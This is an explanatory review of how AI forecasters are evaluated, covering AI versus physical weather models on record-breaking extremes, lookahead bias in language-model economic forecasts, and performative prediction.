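Suppose that the possible temperatures for a certain kind of day follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The perfect forecast of the mean is 38 °C, and over many such days its errors average out to zero. But on the 16% of days that exceed 40 °C, the average temperature is 41.05 °C, so the forecast appears 3.05 degrees too low. On the 2.3% of days above 42 °C, it appears 4.75 degrees too low, and above 44 °C, 6.57 degrees. In general, for a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a threshold t,

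average shortfall = σ φ(a) / [1 − Φ(a)], with a = (t − μ)/σ

where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the share of the curve beyond it.

These shortfalls grow almost linearly, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that growing underprediction, the pattern that looked like a cap, is not by itself evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

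The selection can also reverse a ranking, because a single physical run behaves differently from a forecast of the mean. It follows one possible course of the weather and keeps the full range of real temperatures. Suppose that temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and that a physical run varies by as much and has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. If everything follows a bell curve, the best forecast of the mean is the run's departure from normal multiplied by 0.9. The two forecasts then contain exactly the same information, but they score differently:

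| | Physical run | Forecast of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, all days | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Average forecast on days 10 degrees above normal | 9.0 above | 8.1 above |
| Typical (root-mean-square) error on those days | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The forecast of the mean performs better overall but worse on the hot days. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal, but here extrapolation does not cause it.

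Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. If a score covers only the days on which an extreme occurred, it does not penalize false alarms, and a forecaster can improve the score by predicting extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues knew this and added other checks. In one, they used only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. In another, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down and compared the trade-off between missed records and false alarms. HRES still did better, so selection is probably not the whole explanation. Selection should also have little effect in the first few days, when there is less uncertainty to average over, yet the gap was large then too.

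Zhang then worked with some of the statisticians on the other side of the argument. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with operational versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on the record-breaking weather of 2022. HRES tended to do best when they scored only observed records. The AI models generally did better on scores that covered all days but gave more weight to extremes.

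The choice of score can change which forecast looks better. Suppose the old record is 40 °C. One forecast is 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C (a miss), and another is 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C (a false alarm). If only observed records count, the miss gets a penalty of 4 points (two degrees squared) and the false alarm gets none. On one of the weighted scores that Biegert and colleagues used, the miss gets 1 point and the false alarm gets 3. The AI models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly raised false alarms, so the first score penalised the AI models' typical mistake more heavily and the second penalised HRES's.

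Biegert and colleagues also split the scores into parts. The differences came mainly from miscalibration, meaning forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, and much less from the ability to tell risky days from safe ones. Statistical correction could therefore remove much of the AI models' weakness. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) gives some support to this. It applied the same correction method to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and found that the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES did. However, the method fits the correction to the same outcomes it uses for scoring, so it measures the best a model could achieve. A weather service may not be able to match that on next year's records.

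### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty, because a forecaster can look at the probability they gave to a record instead of their average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physical ensemble. It used temperatures over land in 2022, at lead times of up to five days, and defined records relative to the ERA5 values for 1979 to 2017.

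The researchers also tested the physical ensemble after a standard statistical correction. At each point on the map, the correction replaces the ensemble with a bell curve. The curve's mean is a + b × (ensemble mean), plus a seasonal adjustment, and its variance is γ + δ × (ensemble variance). They fitted the correction on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, so it used no outcomes from the test year. Many weather services already apply a similar correction.

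| | Physical ensemble | Physical, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | reference | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records divided by forecast records, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the first row, every member of the physical ensemble was too cool for roughly two in five records. One such record was set in London on 19 July 2022. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, all the physical members were below the temperature that occurred, while the AI ensembles still gave it substantial probability. With a perfect ensemble of 50 members, about 2% of all outcomes would be above the highest member. The same selection effect would make that share higher for records, but surely not as high as 40%.

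The correction removed most of these misses, which suggests that the physical ensemble's main faults were too narrow a spread and a tendency to forecast temperatures that were too low, systematic errors that can be fixed without AI. But some of that reduction came from forecasting records too often, about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, which also produces more false alarms. The Brier score penalizes both misses and false alarms, and by that measure the correction achieved a little over half of WeatherNext 2's improvement. A weather service that already corrects its forecasts would still gain from the AI ensemble, but much less than the comparison of 39–45% with 9–17% implies.

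According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind these forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Some of the "records" of 2022 may therefore have been lower than temperatures from 2018 to 2021 that the model had trained on, and any such cases don't test extrapolation. The GraphCast version that Zhang and colleagues used for 2020 has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its training data ran through 2019.

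### Heat, cold and wind on a stricter baseline

Van Velthoven and colleagues counted records against the period 1979 to 2021, which deals with this objection. They compared four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast, and the research models ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast) with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. Their main score is a version of the CRPS that covers only values beyond the old record. It includes every day, so false alarms count too.

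Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physical ensemble on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better at two days, but the small GenCast scored 29% worse. The wind gains also shrank as the threshold rose above the record. At a threshold two standard deviations (of the local yearly extremes) above the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 scored about 5% worse than the physical ensemble ten days ahead.

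A better score on records doesn't necessarily mean better warnings of them. In two-day heat forecasts, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record occurred, because it gave records less probability there. On the heat records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physical ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful, since people stop responding to warnings that are repeatedly wrong. But these results are hard to reconcile with Wessel and colleagues' finding that the same model, in the same year, missed far fewer heat records than the physical ensemble.

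### Which dataset counts as the truth

The most likely reason is that the two teams checked the forecasts against different data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. ERA5 uses an older version of ECMWF's physical model with a coarser grid, and the two datasets differ most over mountains and along coasts.

This matters little for averages but a great deal for records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others were close to each other in time and place. The two datasets therefore disagree about roughly half of the events researchers are using to rank the models.

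Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how this affects Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They took the record heat, cold and wind in ERA5 for 2020 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each dataset. The table gives typical errors, in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| Records in 2020 | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against operational analysis | GraphCast, against operational analysis |
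|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For record heat and cold, which model scores better depends on the dataset used to check the forecasts. GraphCast does better against ERA5, which it trained on, and HRES does better against the operational analysis, which it starts from. For record wind, HRES does better against both datasets, so the AI models' weakness on record wind is much more credible than their weakness on record heat.

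Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual convention and checked each model against its own dataset. Pairing Van Velthoven and colleagues' figures in that way gives HRES and GraphCast almost the same temperature error over all cases (0.96 and 0.98 degrees), but HRES has a lower error on record heat (1.16 against 1.42). Two forecasts with equal information would show the same pattern if one aimed at the mean, as in the worked example above. So the result for heat is real, but it is weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

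Weather stations allow a fairer comparison, because neither the AI models nor the physical model trained directly on their readings. Wessel and colleagues checked their ensembles against 5,778 stations. The AI ensembles still outperformed the physical one, with WeatherNext 2 improving the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and by 19% at 3.5 days. But 50–52% of station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. All the models do worse here, partly because a station measures one spot and a grid cell averages over many kilometres. The gap between the AI and physical ensembles is about 12 percentage points, down from about 30 in the earlier comparison, and the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what someone on the ground would notice.

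### Weighing the dispute

The most thorough summary of the field is a review by Messori and colleagues, who searched the literature at the end of October 2026 and reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies comparing AI and physical forecasts of extremes. For extremes within the historical range, they found that AI models mostly do better on temperature and cyclone tracks, physical models tend to do better on an event's peak strength, and the evidence on heavy rain is mixed. For record-breaking extremes, they concluded that physical models still have the advantage.

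That last conclusion rests on very little evidence. Only a handful of the 73 studies dealt with records, and the only global test among them was by Zhang and colleagues. The reviewers excluded preprints, including the October replies. This was reasonable, since the replies haven't yet been peer-reviewed, but it means the review can't settle the dispute over Zhang and colleagues' study. The reviewers mention contrasting results in unpublished work and write that they would not be surprised by further gains for AI.

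The review's case studies show more about how AI models fail. In the Henan floods of 2021, which broke China's record for rain in one hour, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES a few days ahead but underestimated how much fell. When a severe cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, AI models predicted its timing and position better than the physical models in daily use, but not how sharply the temperature would drop. In both cases, the large-scale pattern was familiar enough to forecast, but the local intensity was not. An AI forecast might therefore be a reasonable choice for deciding when and where to send help, but anyone using it to judge whether a dam will hold should be much more careful.

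The October studies are strong evidence against the general claim that AI can't forecast temperatures beyond the historical record. AI ensembles did at least as well as the physical ensemble of 2022 on most measures, including the station check. Biegert and colleagues found single AI forecasts better on several scores, but even they agree that these forecasts predict extremes too rarely, so nobody should take a warning threshold directly from one. For wind, the physical models kept their advantage in most checks of single forecasts, and the ensemble results vary by model.

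These results don't contradict Sun and colleagues. Most new records beat the old one by a small margin, and a global model has usually trained on hotter days somewhere else. Removing every strong cyclone from the archive leaves a much larger gap, because the model then has no similar storms from any region to learn from. The more an event resembles those missing cyclones, the less we can infer from the good results on record heat about how well a model will forecast it.

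### One test year and two variables

The October studies all tested models on 2022, and their large case counts exaggerate how much evidence one year provides. A heatwave that covers 500 grid points for five days produces 5,000 record cases if researchers check twice a day. A model that happened to handle that heatwave well would get credit 5,000 times. Few cases fall far beyond the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues had 28 cases of heat over land at two standard deviations beyond it, and some of these may belong to the same event.

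2022 was also unusual because it was the third year in a row with La Niña, a cooling of the equatorial Pacific. Few heat records were set near the equator, so the test provides the least evidence about the tropics, where Van Velthoven and colleagues note that unprecedented heat is emerging fastest. The 2022 results also varied by region. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records was 31–32% over Asia but only 9–12% over Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where GenCast's improvement was close to zero.

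Such a test is probably easiest to pass for temperature, because temperature changes smoothly from place to place. Neither ensemble study tested rain or gusts, and Van Velthoven and colleagues used a grid with points up to 170 kilometres apart, which hides local peaks. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physical ensemble, so today's version might do better than the one that lost in these comparisons.

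More test years would help with most of this. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Physics World that the team is now running the same kind of evaluation on ensembles from recent probabilistic AI models. But few years are available for a fair test. ECMWF's current AI ensemble was trained on data up to 2024, so only the weather since then can be used. Each retraining on recent data adds more extremes to the model's training range and leaves fewer years for testing how it handles weather outside that range.

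## Economic forecasting and the difficulty of testing it on the past

Economic forecasters mostly predict inflation, output and employment. They usually measure inflation as the change in consumer prices over a year, and output as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. Official figures come out weeks or months after the period they describe, so much of the work is *nowcasting*, or estimating the figure for the current or just-ended month or quarter before its release. Central banks use nowcasts and longer forecasts to set interest rates, which can change the outcomes being forecast.

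### Few outcomes, and some that change

The weather studies counted hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases in one year. Since 1990, the United States has had fewer than 150 quarterly growth figures and only four recessions, the events people most want forecasts to warn them about. Monthly figures provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Annual inflation rates for May and June share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes, so a forecaster who gets one right will probably get the other right too.

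*Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), explains that agencies also revise their first estimates to reflect more data, new seasonal adjustments and better methods. Researchers must therefore choose which version to score a forecast against. They must also give the model the figures as they stood on the forecast date, because revised figures contain information that nobody had then.

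Some simple forecasting methods are hard to beat. One is to assume that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the past year. Another, known as ARIMA, extrapolates a series from its own recent values. These methods work because many economic series change slowly, but this can also make a poor forecaster look good. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500 share index on days after its training data ended. Its answers were off by 17% on average. When the researchers supplied the previous two days' values, the error fell to 0.6% because the index doesn't move much in a day, but the model still got the direction of the change right only 54% of the time.

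### Three kinds of AI forecaster

The most conventional approach is to train a specialised model on tables of past economic data, which can combine many indicators and fit relationships too irregular for a traditional equation. The Czech National Bank's machine-learning model was almost as accurate as the bank's economists at forecasting quarterly growth. A model with similar accuracy to the staff is useful if it is cheap to run and makes different mistakes from them.

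Researchers can also test this kind of model on the past fairly well. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe the usual procedure, in which researchers train the model on data up to some date, forecast the next period, move the date forward by one period and repeat. If they use the figures as first published, the model never has access to later information. They can still get a misleading result by trying many versions and reporting the one that happened to fit.

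Pretrained time-series models, such as Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and Amazon's Chronos, learn from a large collection of series and can forecast a new one without further training. This could help in economics, where a single series is often too short to train a large model. However, a user who doesn't know which series and dates were in the collection may test the model on data it was trained on. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives this warning but does not test these models.

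The third approach is to ask a general-purpose model for a forecast. The model can use news and central-bank statements as well as numbers, and can update its estimate every hour. The best evidence that these advantages lead to good estimates comes from a live test.

### Six months of live nowcasts

Several live forecasting contests test language models, but on general questions. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* set up one for US economic nowcasts. For six months, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all with web search, gave hourly estimates of 16 indicators. The paper compared these estimates with an ARIMA forecast, five nowcasts from regional Federal Reserve banks and Bloomberg's consensus, which is the median estimate of a panel of economists. GPT-5 tied with the consensus overall, though results varied widely between indicators. In simulated betting on the outcomes,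 several of the models were also competitive with the Federal Reserve's nowcasts of GDP and unemployment.

The tie depends on an unusual score. The researchers first estimated how far the stock market typically moves in the 35 minutes around a release when the figure differs from the consensus. They then converted each nowcast into a predicted market move and calculated

score = (E_c − E_m) / (E_c + E_m)

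where E_m is the sum of the model's squared errors in predicting the market and E_c is the same sum for the consensus, which always predicts no move. The consensus therefore scores zero, and a perfect prediction of the market scores 1. This gives more weight to figures that investors care about, such as inflation and jobs.

But markets also move for other reasons. If surprises in the official figures explain 20% of the variation in these market moves, even a model that nowcast every figure perfectly would score only 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. Random guesses that differed from the consensus as much as the official figures did would score about −0.09. Good and bad nowcasters would therefore have similar scores, and six months provides only about 90 releases to tell them apart. The tie is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 is exactly as good as the economists.

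An agent with web search could also find the consensus and repeat it. The researchers checked for copying in three ways and found no evidence of it. They tested only nowcasts made with current information, so the results don't show whether the same models can accurately forecast inflation a year ahead.

The researchers also let the models keep estimating for five days after each release. The models' estimates jumped to the official figure, as expected once it was online. Asking a model about a past month raises the same problem, except that the answer may be in the model's training data.

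### How lookahead bias arises

Waiting for new figures is slow, so many researchers test language models on past events. These tests can suffer from *lookahead bias*, the inflated accuracy that results when the model's training data included the outcomes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) illustrate it in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* with a headline of 28 July 2020, which reported that Kodak's shares had tripled after it won a government loan to make drug ingredients. The next day, the press reported that the shares had kept rising so fast that they triggered 20 trading halts.

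A language model trained on text from 2020 has probably processed both stories. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that words like those in the second story become more likely after words like those in the first. Later, a researcher gives the model only the first headline and asks whether the news is good for the share price. The question contains no information from after 28 July, but the parameters reflect what happened on 29 July. The model answers "good", and the researcher records a successful forecast.

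A researcher can avoid this problem with an ordinary economic model by retraining it only on data from before each test date. Doing the same with a large language model would cost far too much.

The bias can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the 2008 financial crisis might rate the article as optimistic, while one trained on later text might rate it as negative.

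### Recall and reasoning give the same answer

Lopez-Lira and colleagues first measured how much GPT-4o could recall. They gave it a date and the name of an indicator, with no other data, and asked for the value. The table shows its average error in percentage points for dates before and after October 2023, when its training data ended.

| Indicator | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
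|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |

They then argued that a test on the earlier period can't measure forecasting skill at all. The researcher wants to know what the model would have forecast in, say, 2007 if its training had stopped there, but can only test a model trained on data up to 2023. If that model gives the right answer, it may have reasoned from the evidence available in 2007 or reproduced the known outcome. If it gives a wrong answer, it may have reasoned badly or imitated what forecasters were writing in 2007. Each answer is therefore compatible with any forecast that the 2007 version might have made. Statisticians call such a forecast *non-identified*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can determine it.

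The argument is correct, but it applies only to a researcher who has just the model's answers and makes no further assumptions. Researchers can learn more by comparing answers across carefully chosen questions or looking inside the model, as some of the tests below do. The bias also varies from task to task, as Gao and colleagues point out, so a result that it could explain may have another cause.

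A common shortcut is to report a large test on past data and add a small test on recent data as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that the small test has little statistical power. If a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 70% to 55% once it could no longer recall the answers, a researcher would need roughly 77 quarters (19 years) of new data to have a good chance of detecting the fall.

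### Telling the model to ignore later data

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use only information from before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. When they put the instruction only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets, the model was right 97.6% of the time up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterwards. On quarters after its real training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%. There were only six such quarters, enough to show that the 98% did not reflect forecasting skill but too few to measure the model's actual skill.

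The instruction had more effect when the researchers repeated it in the user's message. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. The lower accuracy could mean that the model followed the instruction, but it could equally mean that the model still encoded the outcomes and gave the answers a less informed forecaster would give.

Eliseev and Seleznev, who work at the Bank of Russia, found a way to test whether a model follows an instruction to ignore information from after a given date, without knowing what it would forecast if it did. One of their prompts says that it is May 2005, gives the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It tells the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except those figures. A second prompt is identical except that it says it is February 2030. A model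 that followed the instruction would use no other information about 2005 or 2030, so its two forecasts should be the same.

The researchers did this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts from each prompt, and also asked for forecasts of inflation and growth. All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) gave significantly different forecasts for the real and fake dates. The gaps were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, every model forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when the prompt included the real date.

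This was often not visible in the models' explanations. DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted that a recession was likely, and its explanation used only the supplied figures and looked sensible. But when the same figures were dated 2030, it put more weight on the risk of inflation. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to check for lookahead bias.

One objection is that a model might respond to the date itself, for instance because its training data associates 2030 with particular economic conditions. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared fake dates up to 2035 with one another. They found some differences, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but most were much smaller than the gap between real and fake dates.

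The models also failed a second version of the test, which moved the information cutoff to the forecast date. This version can also detect *context bias*. A model asked about 2005 can draw on detailed training data about the economy of 2005, even if it uses nothing from 2006. In live use, it has no such background on the current month unless someone supplies it. Tests on the past could therefore overstate the model's live accuracy even if it obeyed the date restriction.

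### Blurred recall

Crane and colleagues found subtler problems in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. It recalled unemployment and inflation closely but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth, and it mixed up first estimates with later revisions. When they asked for the first estimate of growth, its answers were best described as a blend of about 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. A model that appears to recall only the past may therefore be using figures that include later corrections.

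Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model's answer for one quarter contained information about the next. They told the model to use no information from after the quarter, then compared its errors with surprises in the following quarter's growth, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each extra point of surprise growth was associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the previous quarter. It is hard to see how a forecaster without later information could foresee a surprise and yet misstate the current quarter in the same direction. However, the pattern appears only after they control for current growth and expectations, and it disappears when they analyse the full period from 1960 to 2024. They call the evidence preliminary.

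The model's simulated forecasts for 1995 to 2019 were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, and often slightly better. They were also only a little less accurate than its answers when it was free to use the actual outcome, as we would expect if the instruction did little to stop the model from using what it knew about the future. The comparison with professionals is therefore weak evidence of the model's forecasting ability.

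### Masking names and dates

Another remedy is to remove the details that would let a model recognise a case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and replaced the names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta or Microsoft, and in 31% of calls by small companies.

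Masking worked better on short texts. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o identified the company 7.5% of the time among the largest firms, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. But a short text also gives a forecaster less information, so a poor result might only mean that the masking removed useful details.

A whole economy is probably harder to mask than a company. Inflation of 4.2% with interest rates at zero is enough to suggest the United States in 2021, even without a name or date. The fake date of 2030 is also a form of masking, and Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that forecasts made with it might one day provide a fair test on the past. That would first require a model that uses only information from before the cutoff, and none of theirs did.

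### Models with an early training cutoff

A model that has never trained on later text can't recall it. Gao and colleagues describe ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, two families of language models whose versions each train only on text available up to the end of a given year. The models' developers used them to recheck an earlier result on predicting share prices from news, and found that lookahead bias had inflated it only modestly.

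The drawback is that ChronoGPT is small, with 1.5 billion parameters. Eliseev and Seleznev describe such models as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models. A good result from ChronoGPT would support using it, but neither a good nor a bad result would show whether a much larger model trained on different data forecasts well.

Researchers can also test an old commercial model on data from after its training cutoff. In a Bank of England staff paper, *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data ended in September 2021, which leaves several years of later UK inflation to test it on. However, a longer test period requires a more outdated model.

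### Measuring how familiar a text is

The *lookahead propensity* test tries to detect the bias instead of preventing it. Gao and colleagues start from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word (a *token*) in a text, given what comes before it. Unusual words get low probabilities in an unfamiliar text and higher ones in a text from the training data. The measure takes the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages them:

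LAP = exp[(1/k) Σ log pᵢ]

where k is the number of tokens in that group and pᵢ is the probability of each. If a model's forecasts are more accurate on texts with a high LAP, some of the accuracy probably comes from memory.

The researchers asked Llama-3.3, an open model from Meta, to predict the next day's share price movements from company headlines. For headlines of average familiarity, a forecast one standard deviation more positive was associated with a return about 0.2 percentage points higher. For headlines one standard deviation more familiar than average, this difference in returns was 0.077 percentage points larger, an increase of more than a third. The researchers found a similar pattern when the model predicted companies' investment spending from earnings calls.

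Heavily reported events might be easier to predict, which would produce the same result without any recall. The researchers checked this by running the test on an older model, Llama-2, with headlines from after its release. Familiarity then made no significant difference, which supports their interpretation. The measure is rough, however. In an earlier evaluation that paired texts from the training data with texts from outside it, the measure scored the training text higher in only 72% of pairs. It also requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The researchers applied it to companies, so their results don't show how large the bias is for inflation or GDP.

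### Simulated and live forecasts of inflation

Alam and colleagues compared simulated and live forecasts from the same model. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. Later, they asked it nearly the same question with dates from January 2019 to April 2024 and told it not to use information from after each date. They treated April 2023 as the end of its training data, though OpenAI has also given December 2023. The table compares its nowcasts, or forecasts for the current month, with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

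| Period | GPT-4 Turbo, mean squared error | Cleveland Fed, mean squared error | Ratio | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, before the training cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Simulated, after the cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

Alam and colleagues concluded that the live forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale". They were stale because the forecasts for the following year hardly changed from month to month, regardless of how inflation had moved. The simulated forecasts from before the cutoff had followed the large swings in inflation and looked competitive with the benchmark, even though their squared error was twice as high.

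GPT-4 Turbo's squared error was lower in the live period than in either simulation, but inflation was also much calmer by then. Its typical live error was about 0.28 percentage points, compared with about 0.10 for the Cleveland Fed. It got the direction of change wrong in 7 of 13 months, against 2 for the Cleveland Fed. The roughly 9,900 hourly queries cover only 14 monthly outcomes, so the ratios are too uncertain to interpret precisely.

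The middle row is the most informative. The model's relative performance collapsed at the training cutoff, while the researchers were still simulating forecasts for the past. Lookahead bias would produce this, but so would context bias, since the model also lost its background information about the economy. The researchers found more direct evidence of recall when they set the date to May 2021 and asked about inflation a year later, and 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.53%.

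ChatMacro tested its model under very different conditions from the live test in which GPT-5 tied with economists, so the two results may not contradict each other. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, so by June 2025 it was nowcasting inflation without any data from at least the previous 18 months. An economist without data for that long would probably do badly too. GPT-5 is a newer model and could search for recent figures. Alam and colleagues tried giving GPT-4 Turbo the top ten search results, which made its forecasts move more but did not necessarily make them more accurate. Current information may therefore not be enough by itself, but comparing these two studies cannot separate its effect from that of a better model.

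### Which models have faced live tests

| Work | Models | Test on outcomes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Live, 14 months, without web search |
| *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Live, six months, with web search |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o | 17 months of later data, queried afterwards |
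| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.3 and Llama-2 | 16 months of later headlines, Llama-2 only |
| Crane and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No separate forecasting test |
| Eliseev and Seleznev | Kimi-K2, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 | None |

The newest models in these tests came out in 2025. Later models may well forecast better, but a test on the past would be even less able to show it, because their training data covers more of that past. Each new model also starts with no record of forecasts made before the outcomes were known. To build one, a central bank has to keep one version of the model fixed and store its forecasts before each official data release. After a year, it would have only twelve monthly inflation figures to check them against, and the developer might already have withdrawn the model.

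## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasting a hurricane's track doesn't change it, so forecasters can measure their error by comparing the predicted track with the actual one. The harm a hurricane does can depend on the forecast, because people act on warnings. Suppose forecasters warn that a storm will kill 200 people, the town evacuates, and five people die. The forecast looks badly wrong, but the warning may be the reason so few people died.

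A *performative forecast* changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. It is *self-fulfilling* if their reaction moves the outcome towards the forecast and *self-defeating* if it moves the outcome away. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions of where crimes will happen can be self-defeating if police go there and deter them. Economic forecasts can be either. A forecast of high inflation may lead firms to raise their prices, or it may lead the central bank to raise interest rates and bring inflation down.

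### Retraining on the forecast's own effects

A simple model shows what can happen. Suppose inflation y depends on the published forecast f:

y = a + bf

Here, *a* is what inflation would be if nobody acted on the forecast, and *b* is how much inflation changes for each point added to the forecast. A positive *b* makes the forecast self-fulfilling, and a negative *b* makes it self-defeating.

Let a = 2 and b = 0.5. A forecaster who has only studied a period when nobody acted on forecasts will predict 2% inflation. Firms act on the published forecast, and inflation is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3%. The forecaster retrains on the new outcome and publishes 3%, and inflation rises to 3.5%. The table shows the published forecasts for this and two other values of b.

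| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 10.7 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| Eventually | settles at 4 | grows without limit | swings ever more widely |

A forecast of a/(1 − b) would come exactly true, and with b = 0.5 that value is 4. Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from this value by b, so the forecasts settle only if b is between −1 and 1. No real economy would follow such a simple equation for long, but the example shows that retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for a model that has become inaccurate, can make the errors grow.

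Even when the forecasts settle, the result may be bad. A forecast of 4% inflation has no error, yet inflation is twice what it would have been without the forecast. A record of accurate forecasts therefore doesn't show that they were harmless.

Researchers can't detect any of this with a *backtest*, or test on past data, from the period when nobody acted on the forecast. Inflation was 2% then regardless of b, so the test measures a but not b. A forecast of 2% gets a perfect score in all three cases, but the first published forecast is wrong by 1 percentage point when b = 0.5 and by 2.4 points in the other two cases. Eliminating lookahead bias would not solve this problem.

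To estimate b, someone has to publish different forecasts and compare what follows. In the first example, raising the forecast from 2 to 3 raised inflation from 3 to 3.5, so b is 0.5. In practice, a also changes, and forecasters raise their forecasts when they expect a to rise, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the change in a. Choosing forecasts at random would separate them, but a central bank can hardly publish random inflation forecasts.

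### Stable points

Perdomo and colleagues generalised this problem to any model trained on data. They write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on that model, and ℓ for the penalty on a prediction. A model is *performatively stable* if

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In words, no other model would do better on the data that results from using this one, so retraining returns the same model. In the example with b = 0.5, the stable point is a forecast of 4.

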